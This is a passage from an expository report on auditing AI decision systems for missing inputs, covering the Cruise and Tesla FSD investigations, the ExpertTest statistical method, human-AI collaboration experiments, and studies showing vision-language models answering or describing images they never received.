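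The crash therefore involves both problems, and the classification depends on which decision we look at. Better perception would have let the car use its own evidence. Requiring the car to stay put after hitting something until a person had checked would have closed the gap between the car and the staff without a new sensor. Koopman argues for at least that much when the car has probably struck a pedestrian and lost track of them. But a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and the city had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. A few seconds' wait seems easy to justify after a likely collision with a person, but perhaps not after every unexplained bump.

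The technical analysis found that no hardware or software component had broken, so an inspection that looked only for faulty parts would have passed the car. Cruise's crisis team also lacked information at first. The remote staff, who were contractors, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise did not volunteer the dragging to regulators. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and it suspended its public robotaxi service for an extended period. The completeness of an incident file depends on what the company is willing to include, and this one became public largely because the omission caused a scandal.

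### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns a failure that recurred in common driving conditions. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 based on four reported crashes, and by March 2026 it had identified nine, including one that killed someone and another that caused an injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD warned of glare or dust too late or not at all. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

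On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. That figure counts vehicles with the software, whether or not they have shown the problem. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains.

Tesla built a system to detect degraded vision when it began moving away from radar in 2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and a day after reporting it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but "affected" could mean anything from a slightly earlier alert to no crash. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that it had developed a way of counting photons directly that eliminates the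 effect of glare on the cameras. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still didn't know when the update had gone out or which cars had it, and it had concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks how the software performs in fog, smoke and glare, and requests everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Radar can work through glare and dust, so it could plausibly have detected some of the vehicles that FSD missed, but the document's title isn't evidence that radar would have prevented these crashes. Establishing that would require comparing cars with and without radar in the same conditions.

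FSD's safety also depends on the driver, whom Tesla requires to supervise it. The driver's eyes are a separate source of information, but they help only if the driver is watching the road, and low sun can dazzle people too. In its letter, NHTSA lists public statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, a user wondered about texting while FSD drove, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the software was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

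Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA allowed more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

### What nine crashes can't show

The nine crashes are probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

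Even a full count would need to be compared with the amount of driving. The monthly mileage in each driving mode, requested in the July letter, would help to estimate an overall crash rate. An estimate for poor visibility would also require FSD's mileage in glare, fog or dust, and the crash rate for manual driving in the same conditions.

The crash files also can't show how often the detection system works. If the system detects glare in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash and so no file. A detector that catches 99% of dangerous episodes and one that catches 50% could both produce a set of files in which the warning always came too late.

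Outsiders have even less information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted federal crash records. The three deaths they describe are separate from the nine visibility crashes, and a report that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

### Noticing that a channel has failed

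NHTSA defines the alleged defect in the Tesla case as the failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, which is narrower than poor vision. A car that can't see through fog may still be reasonably safe if it recognises this early and hands over to the driver, while a car with better cameras may be more dangerous if it carries on without a warning on the few occasions when they fail. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these cars, so an auditor has to test separately whether the system detects its own degraded state.

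The warning must also come early enough for the driver to act on it. At 60 mph, a car travels 88 feet a second. Suppose a stationary vehicle is ahead in the glare, the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up and brake, and the car then needs about 170 feet to stop. The alert has to come at least 390 feet away, or roughly four and a half seconds before the car would hit the vehicle. If it comes only one second before, the system has detected the vehicle, but the car will hit it before the driver has touched the brake. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for each delay between an obstruction coming into view and the software recognising it, alerting the driver and disengaging.

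More sensitive detectors cause more false alarms. Suppose a car's cameras are badly impaired in one minute of every 1,000. A detector that catches 90% of the impaired minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the clear ones will be wrong in about 11 of every 12 alerts, and many drivers will learn to ignore it. If the manufacturer raises the threshold so that the detector flags only 0.1% of clear minutes, the alerts become much more credible, but the detector might then catch only 60% of the impaired minutes, which would quadruple the share it misses from 10% to 40%.

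Tesla's actual figures aren't public. NHTSA has asked for them, and for details of any changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms and how those changes affected the number of missed detections. The agency has also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, the alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen could miss it.

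The Cruise incident shows that detecting a problem can help even when the software misidentifies it. The car never detected that it was dragging a person, but it did detect wheel slip, caused by the pedestrian's body resisting its motion, and stopped after 20 feet. Without that, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The signal came four seconds after the car began to move, so it limited the harm but did not prevent it.

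A car can detect wheel slip by comparing how far it moved with how far the turning of its wheels should have moved it. Software can detect glare in a similar way if the image loses contrast or familiar objects vanish. A structural gap produces no such change. A car without radar receives all the inputs its designers planned for, and a telephone system gets no error message when it can't examine a patient's abdomen. Some AI models don't detect even that an expected input is missing, and describe images that nobody gave them. A monitor that watches the existing channels can find only degraded inputs, so a person has to identify the structural gaps.

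Removing a channel can also make it harder to detect when the others fail. If radar detects a vehicle 200 feet ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the mismatch indicates that one of them is wrong, even if the software can't determine which. A camera-only car has to check its cameras mostly against their own images, where a bank of dust that hides the car ahead can look much like an empty road.

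## Testing whether experts use information the model never receives

A structural gap triggers no warning in the system, but the records of people who used to make the same decision can reveal it. If experts can distinguish between cases with identical model inputs better than chance, they must know something the inputs don't contain. Alur and colleagues built a statistical test, ExpertTest, on this idea. For each past case, it needs the inputs the model would have received, the expert's decision and the outcome.

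An expert may have useful information that the model lacks and still be less accurate, so comparing their accuracy can't replace this test. Alur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on two quantities. The algorithm receives one of them and uses it precisely. The expert observes both, but notices only whether each is high or low, and is also inconsistent. The algorithm can be much more accurate, even though the expert's predictions contain information about the quantity the algorithm never receives. As a real case of inconsistency, they cite a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team.

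### How ExpertTest works

Call the model's inputs X, the outcome Y and the expert's decision Ŷ. The null hypothesis is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. In other words, among cases with the same inputs, knowing what the expert decided doesn't help to predict what happened. If this is false, the expert's decisions contain information that no model could extract from X. The test has four steps:

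1. Pair cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, using each case at most once.
2. Count the errors that the experts made in these pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two expert decisions but leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and find the share of shuffled datasets that have fewer errors than the real one, settling ties at random.

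That share is, in effect, the p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the two decisions in an identical pair are interchangeable, and the real record should look like any other shuffle. If only 1% of the shuffles do better than the experts, luck alone is a poor explanation for the experts' result.

Suppose the model receives the same inputs for two bleeding patients, and a physician admits one and discharges the other. The admitted patient needs an urgent procedure and the discharged one recovers at home. Swapping the decisions would create two errors, so this pair counts in the physician's favour. If the physician had admitted both patients, or if both had recovered without treatment, the swap would not change the number of errors. Only pairs that differ in both decision and outcome are informative.

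Inexact pairs weaken the test, because an expert may treat two patients differently because of a recorded difference between them. Alur and colleagues prove an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, but small mismatches can raise it sharply. Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, one arrangement of the two decisions in the least well-matched of 500 pairs is 50.1% likely instead of 50%. The limit then rises by 39 percentage points. The true rate may be far lower, but the guarantee is then of little use.

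### The emergency-room study

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals in one health system between 2014 and 2018. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted in that time. By this standard, the most accurate cutoff on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score made fewer errors than the physicians but missed far more of the patients who needed admission.

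| Pairs compared (identical unless noted) | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808, including 265 inexact pairs | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In the test with 500 identical pairs, 21 swaps made the physicians' results worse and 2 made them better. If the physicians had no private information, each of those 23 swaps would have been equally likely to make their results better or worse, and a split at least this favourable to them would occur about once in 30,000 attempts. The published p-value is larger because the test used 1,000 shuffles, which can't produce a value below about 0.001.

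The other 477 pairs were uninformative, largely because the physicians admitted 86% of all patients. A hospital with a few hundred records might therefore find nothing even if its physicians had useful private information.

The p-value measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the advantage. Of the 1,000 identical pairs, 44 were informative. The physicians made 4 errors in those pairs, whereas random swapping would produce 44 errors on average. They therefore avoided 20 missed bleeds and 20 needless admissions among 2,000 patients. That total is modest, but avoiding 20 missed bleeds could matter a great deal.

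An auditor should check two other explanations before attributing the result to a missing channel. One is that the score discards detail. It records pulse only as above or below a cutoff and sorts blood-test results into bands, so physicians could have used the exact readings to distinguish patients whom the score treats as identical. A better model could use those readings too. Alur and colleagues got similar results with alternative definitions of the inputs, but an auditor should still run the test on the most detailed inputs the model could receive.

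Admission may also affect the outcome. An admitted patient might have a procedure because a specialist is available, while a similar patient sent home recovers without one. The physicians would then look perceptive even if they had no private information. At these hospitals, a gastrointestinal specialist usually decided on the procedure, not the emergency physician who admitted the patient, and some mistaken discharges show up as readmissions. Both facts reduce the problem, but the test itself does not account for decisions that influence outcomes.

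### Where human judgment helps

ExpertTest doesn't identify which patients would benefit from a physician's judgment. The follow-up by Alur and colleagues addresses this by sorting the same patients into groups using the looser criterion described earlier, algorithmic indistinguishability. The method checks whether physicians' decisions still predict the outcome within each group, and uses their judgment in the groups where they do.

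Among 724 patients held out for testing, adding the physicians' decisions lowered the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, a change that was not statistically significant. The groups were more useful for deciding which patients to leave to a physician. In each of the seven groups, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the physician decide, which gives 2,187 possible rules. The table compares two of these rules with the physicians' own decisions.

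| Rule | Decisions made without a physician | Admitted, of patients who needed it | Admitted, of patients who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decides every case | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit the whole highest-risk group; physician decides the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Physician decides in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

Automating the highest-risk group changes nothing in these data because the physicians admitted everyone in it. The rule in the last row would avoid about 136 needless admissions per 1,000 patients but miss about 10 more patients who needed admission. It is better only if missing a patient is less than about 14 times as bad as admitting one needlessly. It also fails to meet clinical guidelines, which call for catching at least 99% of patients who need admission. Its results may somewhat overstate its performance because the researchers tried all 2,187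 rules on the same 724 patients.

Useful human judgment within one of these groups does not prove that the experts have private information. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight algorithms flagged the same 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total. In this group, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients without the condition but missed 7% to 27% of those with it.

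But the radiologists, like the algorithms, saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information. Their advantage came from reading the same image differently, and a better model might match it, so this result is not evidence of a structural gap.

In another task from the same paper, people did have information that the algorithms lacked. They looked at a group's photo and predicted whether the group had succeeded in an escape-room puzzle, while the algorithms received only 33 features extracted from the photo, such as the number of people and their ages. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a predictor built from those features. Even so, in every batch of photos that the predictor scored similarly, people's predictions still gave information about which groups had succeeded. A plausible reason is that people saw the photo itself, and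 a developer could close that gap by giving the photo to a model that can read images.

### Experiments that control who knows what

Tests on past decisions provide only indirect evidence that experts had information the model didn't have. An experiment can show the effect of that information much more clearly by giving it to some people and withholding it from others.

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with house prices. They trained an AI model on each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but gave it no photos. Online participants estimated the prices of 15 houses from the same facts, then saw the AI's estimate and adjusted it. Of the 101 participants in the analysis, 48 also had a photo of each house.

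| Average error | Participants without photos | Participants with photos |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person adjusting the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The people with photos were still much worse than the AI when they worked alone, but they improved its estimates by about 9%. Without photos, people improved the estimates by under 2%, which could have been chance. Comparing only how well the person and the AI each did alone would have suggested dropping the person in both cases.

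The photos reduced people's own errors by about $50,800 but reduced the errors of the combined estimates by only $12,100. A source that is useful by itself may add less to information already in use. Poor adjustments also explain some of the gap. Participants with photos would have reduced the AI's average error by about $62,000 if they had always used the better of their own estimate or the AI's. Their helpful adjustments achieved 45% of that reduction, but other adjustments made the estimates worse and canceled almost half of the gain.

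*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic experiment with 227 professional radiologists. All of them saw chest X-rays, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray. Radiologists usually have this information, but privacy rules and practical obstacles make it hard to obtain for training an AI.

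The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions didn't improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means closeness to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The experiment therefore can't show how often the history brought a diagnosis closer to the truth, but it does show that the history contains useful information that the image lacks.

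The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model that best fits this behaviour is one in which radiologists give the AI's predictions too little weight and treat them as independent evidence, even though both they and the AI used the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found that people underweight them.

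The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, as in Amin and colleagues' model. Someone who only gives the advice too little weight still benefits from it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculate that, for most patients, either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, provide a way to measure the value of private information. They train one predictor on the AI's output alone and another on both that output and the human's decision. The difference in the best achievable results is the value the human adds. They applied this method to radiologists' written reports and five image models, using blood tests associated with heart problems as the reference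 standard. The reports added information to every model, and every model added information to the reports. This is useful evidence that each side contributes something, because the reference standard didn't depend on another radiologist's opinion. But the reports might add information partly because radiologists are skilled at reading images, so the result doesn't isolate the value of private information.

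The same paper tested the reverse situation, in which an AI has information that people can't use. Each of 421 participants received estimates from one of two equally accurate AI models. One model used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from the participants. The extra information made little difference by itself. Across all conditions, that model's estimates reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model. When an explanation highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points, respectively. If such explanations also work in the other direction, telling human reviewers which facts the system lacks might help them do better.

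### When people override a good model

People who can override a model often make its decisions worse. A meta-analysis cited by Guo and colleagues found that people and AI together perform worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), however, people who had the final say after seeing a language model's recommendation did about 10% better than the best alternative without that collaboration. An organization therefore can't assume that a person's private information will improve the final decision.

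Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence, because judges can learn things from a defendant that a risk score doesn't include. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large US city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation but could overrule it. To separate skill from leniency, they compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Detained defendants can't miss a court date, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate, from other judges' results, how those defendants would have behaved if released.

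The judges' overrides increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Private information seems to explain much of the difference between the better and weaker judges. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded information. The better judges outperformed this imitation of themselves, so what they added to the recorded information was useful. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that they added mostly noise.

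The weaker judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other defendants with low recorded risk. In a survey about setting cash bail, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These answers are only suggestive, but an auditor can use them to identify specific missing facts to investigate.

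So the poor average performance of overrides is a good reason not to give every judge an unrestricted right to override, but it doesn't show that the algorithm has all the relevant information. A city that automated these decisions would probably have less misconduct than it does with its present judges, but it would lose the information that the best judges use. It could instead find out what those judges ask about and add it to the algorithm, or limit overrides to judges whose past overrides have helped.

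Pressing judges to follow the algorithm may not achieve much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, but misconduct changed little.

Because judges vary, using ExpertTest on experts separately, or in groups chosen by their performance on earlier cases, can find private information that a pooled test would miss. Suppose a single judge decides both cases in each pair, and one judge in ten makes the right choice in 80% of informative pairs while the rest do so in 50%. The pooled figure is 53%, and an auditor would need about 1,700 informative pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. Fewer than 20 would be enough if the auditor tested only the good judges.

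### What a result leaves open

A positive result doesn't show which information the model lacks. Knowing which patients take blood thinners could plausibly explain the emergency physicians' advantage, but Alur and colleagues didn't test this. An auditor could ask physicians to record for several months whether each patient takes them, then add this fact to the model's inputs and repeat the test. If the informative pairs now split about evenly, that knowledge probably explains the advantage. A higher p-value alone would be weaker evidence, because adding an input leaves fewer identical pairs, which can itself raise the p-value.

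*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) shows how to rank candidate facts that have already been recorded. The method estimates how much each fact, or combination of facts, could improve on the decisions already made. In data on detecting faked videos, a flickering face had the most unused value for people and the least for the AI. The method can't find facts that nobody recorded, so interviews with experts still have to come first.

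Comparable cases are harder to find for modern AI systems. Many patients have identical inputs to a score with nine coarse inputs, but a language model that reads transcripts will almost never receive the same call twice. An auditor can instead compare cases that get the same prediction from the model, which Alur and colleagues allow as a special case of their test. A positive result then means that the expert adds something to this model's predictions. The expert might be using information the model never receives, or might be using something in the transcript that the model failed to use.

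A negative result is easier to misread than a positive one, because ExpertTest can't detect that a fact is missing if the experts don't have it either. Suppose a telephone service tests its system against the decisions of its own nurses. Neither the nurses nor the system can press on a caller's abdomen, so the result may well be negative however many surgical cases they both miss. The result can also be negative if experts have the fact but don't use it, or if they make the same decision for nearly everyone.

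To look for the effect of palpation, the service would need records from clinicians who examined their patients and the answers those patients would have given by telephone. Few services are likely to have both, so most would have to start collecting them before the audit.

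## Benchmarks that can be passed without the input they are meant to test

Developers often cite benchmark scores in support of a system, but a system can score well on questions about images without using the images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, correctly answered 91.8% of 452 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays without being given the X-rays. Each question asked whether a particular finding was present. The correct answer was always yes in this set, and the model answers yes to most questions of this kind.

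An input-removal test withholds or swaps one input, such as an image, to see whether a system's answers depend on it. The test can reveal that the question didn't require the image, that the model didn't use the image, or that the model failed to detect that the image was missing. These problems call for different limits on the system's authority, so an auditor has to distinguish between them.

### Why ignoring the image costs so little

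A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, learns by trying to give a high probability to the right answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much a model loses in training if it ignores the image. Write A for the answer, Q for the question, V for the image and H for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Then:

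loss from ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The value of information here is how much the input reduces the training loss. Suppose the image always determines the answer. If half of the answers to a certain yes-or-no question are yes, ignoring the image adds one bit to the loss per question. If 90% are yes, it adds only 0.47 bits, and a model that always answers yes is right nine times out of ten.

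Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so the model doesn't learn from them to decline such questions. Ahmed and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, only on questions with correct images. Before this training, the model answered 45% of questions with a blank or wrong image as if the image supported the question. Afterward, it did so for 96%.

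### When the question doesn't need the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., March 2026), a Stanford study, tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. Each model answered the questions with the images and then again without them, with the same prompts and no warning that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

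This measure understates how much the images matter, because a model gets some answers right by luck. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and about 48% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-5.1 kept only 45% of its accuracy above that level. The average also hides differences between models. The study's counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on two of the medical benchmarks.

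Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it outperformed all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that described X-rays it had never received.

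The comparison with radiologists is unfair in one respect, because the small model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source and they hadn't. But that practice is also why the result discredits the test. The model had learned how the benchmark's questions and answer options tend to go together. Hospital X-rays don't come with four answer options, so the model would deserve no authority over them, despite having the best score.

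### Guessing and silent removal

To find questions that can be answered without an image, researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks to compare this method with removing the image without telling the model. Accuracy was lower in most categories when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, for example, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

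Their explanation is that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. A model that hasn't been told to guess behaves as though an image exists and describes one that would fit. This seems to draw on patterns in the benchmark that the cautious approach doesn't use. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the answers and did not observe it inside the model. The guessing instruction also asked the model to give its reasons, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

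A test that tells a model to guess without the image can underestimate how many questions the model can answer from the text. It also doesn't resemble what goes wrong in practice, because a model usually isn't told to guess when an upload fails. To find out what the system will do in that situation, an auditor should remove the image without telling the model.

### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for removing questions that models can answer without the image:

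1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark, with the images silently removed.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any available training data, and delete whatever else it can answer.
4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with the images restored.

They applied it to three benchmarks without the optional step, and only 23% to 26% of the questions remained. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three. On MicroVQA, which tests the interpretation of microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

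The method itself caused part of that fall. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing, since MicroVQA has five options per question. But the cleaned test contains only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so it would have scored zero if it had given the same answers with the image. The 15.4% is the share of these questions on which adding the image led it to the right answer, and is a poor guide to how often the model would be right on ordinary cases.

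B-Clean also deletes many questions that do need the image. If three models guessed independently at random on a five-option test, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would delete that 49% even if every question needed the image. It can also keep questions that don't need the image, because a model outside the comparison might be able to answer some of the remaining questions from the text. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend it only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

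### The answer depends on the kind of decision

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 2,579 questions with images from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions, then repeated the questions without the images. They compared each model's two answers to each question, which could be right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, or wrong both times. Subtracting the share right only without the image from the share right only with it gives the images' net effect on accuracy.

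Comparing results question by question matters because gains and losses can cancel out. For Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, the images improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. But it answered 8.3% of questions correctly only with the image and 8.0% only without it, so the image did affect its answers. Some of these differences may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Running the test twice with the images would show how much answers vary by chance.

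For the six proprietary models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, removing the images lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and by 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam. The nurses' figure is imprecise because the published scores imply only 36 questions. The difference is plausibly due to how much of the images' information the text also provides. Many of the physicians' images are scans, and the written case often gives enough detail to identify the disease. The nurses' images are mostly charts and tables, and the text doesn't repeat their numbers.

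An auditor should therefore run the removal test separately for each class of decision, on cases like those the system will receive. Exam questions are a poor substitute because someone has already written the important facts into them. If the system does equally well on real cases without the image, a missing image is no reason to withhold authority over that class. But its score on those cases doesn't show that it can be trusted with a class that does need the image.

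### When the model ignores the image

A model can ignore an image even when the question can't be answered without it. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for this in June 2026 with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question the same and changed the image.

| What the model received | What the change isolates |
|---|---|
| Another patient's X-ray with the same correct answer | How often answers change when they shouldn't |
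| Another patient's X-ray with the opposite correct answer | Whether answers follow the finding in the question |
| The original with a black box over the region a radiologist had marked | Whether answers depend on that region |
| The original with an equally large black box elsewhere | How much any black box disturbs the model |
| No X-ray, random noise or a photograph of a cat | The model's default answer without evidence |

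The last test is the simplest, but its results can be hard to interpret. When shown noise or the cat, the three models that made the most use of X-rays said no whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy was then just the share of questions whose correct answer was no. A test with more healthy patients would have raised their accuracy without any change in how they used the images.

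The swaps avoid this problem because the model always receives a real X-ray. An ideal system would keep all its originally correct answers when the swap leaves the correct answer the same, and change all of them when the swap reverses it. The table shows the results for the five systems that received both image and text.

| System | Answers changed, same correct answer | Answers changed, opposite correct answer |
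|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral's answers sometimes changed when the X-ray was swapped, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed, so they didn't depend on the finding. A test that only checked whether a swap changes any answers would have wrongly passed Mistral. The other three models used the X-ray, but roughly half of their correct answers stayed the same when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

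On the full set of questions, MedGemma-27B scored 55.3% with only the text, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral, which had the images.

A swap can't show which part of the X-ray a model relies on. X-rays with fluid in the lungs may be more likely to show tubes and other equipment, for example, and a model could use those instead of the fluid. The black boxes test this more directly. Covering the marked region changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the image, while covering an area of the same size in a comparable position changed between 10% and 15%. The marked region therefore mattered more, though for Qwen3-VL the difference was only four percentage points.

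A model may score low on the box test even if it uses the right part of the image, because evidence may remain visible around the box. When two radiologists read 100 of these X-rays, covering the marked region changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of the other's. Radiologists also judged fewer than half of a sample of the boxes to be accurate. The opposite-answer swap is a better test of whether a model uses the image, and it doesn't require marked regions or access to the model's internals.

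Lotfinia and colleagues tested only models with publicly released weights, so their figures don't describe the leading commercial models of late 2026, though their method would work on those too. An auditor can't check the model's confidence instead, because confidence was lower, on average, for correct answers that depended on the marked region than for correct answers that didn't.

Consistent answers don't show that a model is using the image either. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) reworded questions about chest X-rays without changing their meaning. MedGemma-27B, this time given the images, gave contradictory answers to 9.4% of the questions, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when a blank image replaced the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer as before to 85% of the questions, and the smaller one to 66%, so some of the larger model's consistency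 probably came from relying on the text.

### When text overrides the image

In many deployments, a model receives an image together with notes from the patient's record. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the image and the notes disagree. They asked models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal, was abnormal. In one condition, they replaced the notes with those of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. In another, they kept the notes and replaced the X-ray. They scored all answers against the original diagnosis.

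| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| Original X-ray, opposite text | 18% | 17% |
| Opposite X-ray, original text | 82% | 82% |

A model that read only the text and was right 83% of the time would be right about 17% of the time once the text pointed to the opposite answer. Both models scored almost exactly that. They could get some information from an X-ray alone, but the X-ray made almost no difference when they also had text. Telling the models to prioritize the image didn't meaningfully change the results.

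Following the text isn't always a mistake. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text in some places as clinical history and in others as a radiologist's report. A report states what an expert saw in the X-ray, so it would often be more reliable than the model's own reading. But the text might be wrong, out of date or about another patient. The X-ray should then show the error, and these models would miss it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may weigh the two sources better.

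When a hospital decides how much authority to grant a system, it should count an image the system ignores as one the system never received. If the system merely repeats the notes, the hospital can't treat it as a second reader of the X-ray, and anyone who approves its decisions needs to look at the X-ray themselves. Unlike a structural gap, this problem may disappear with a better model, so the swaps are worth repeating after each update.

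### When the image never arrives

A model that uses images well can still fail if it doesn't notice that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base answers on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

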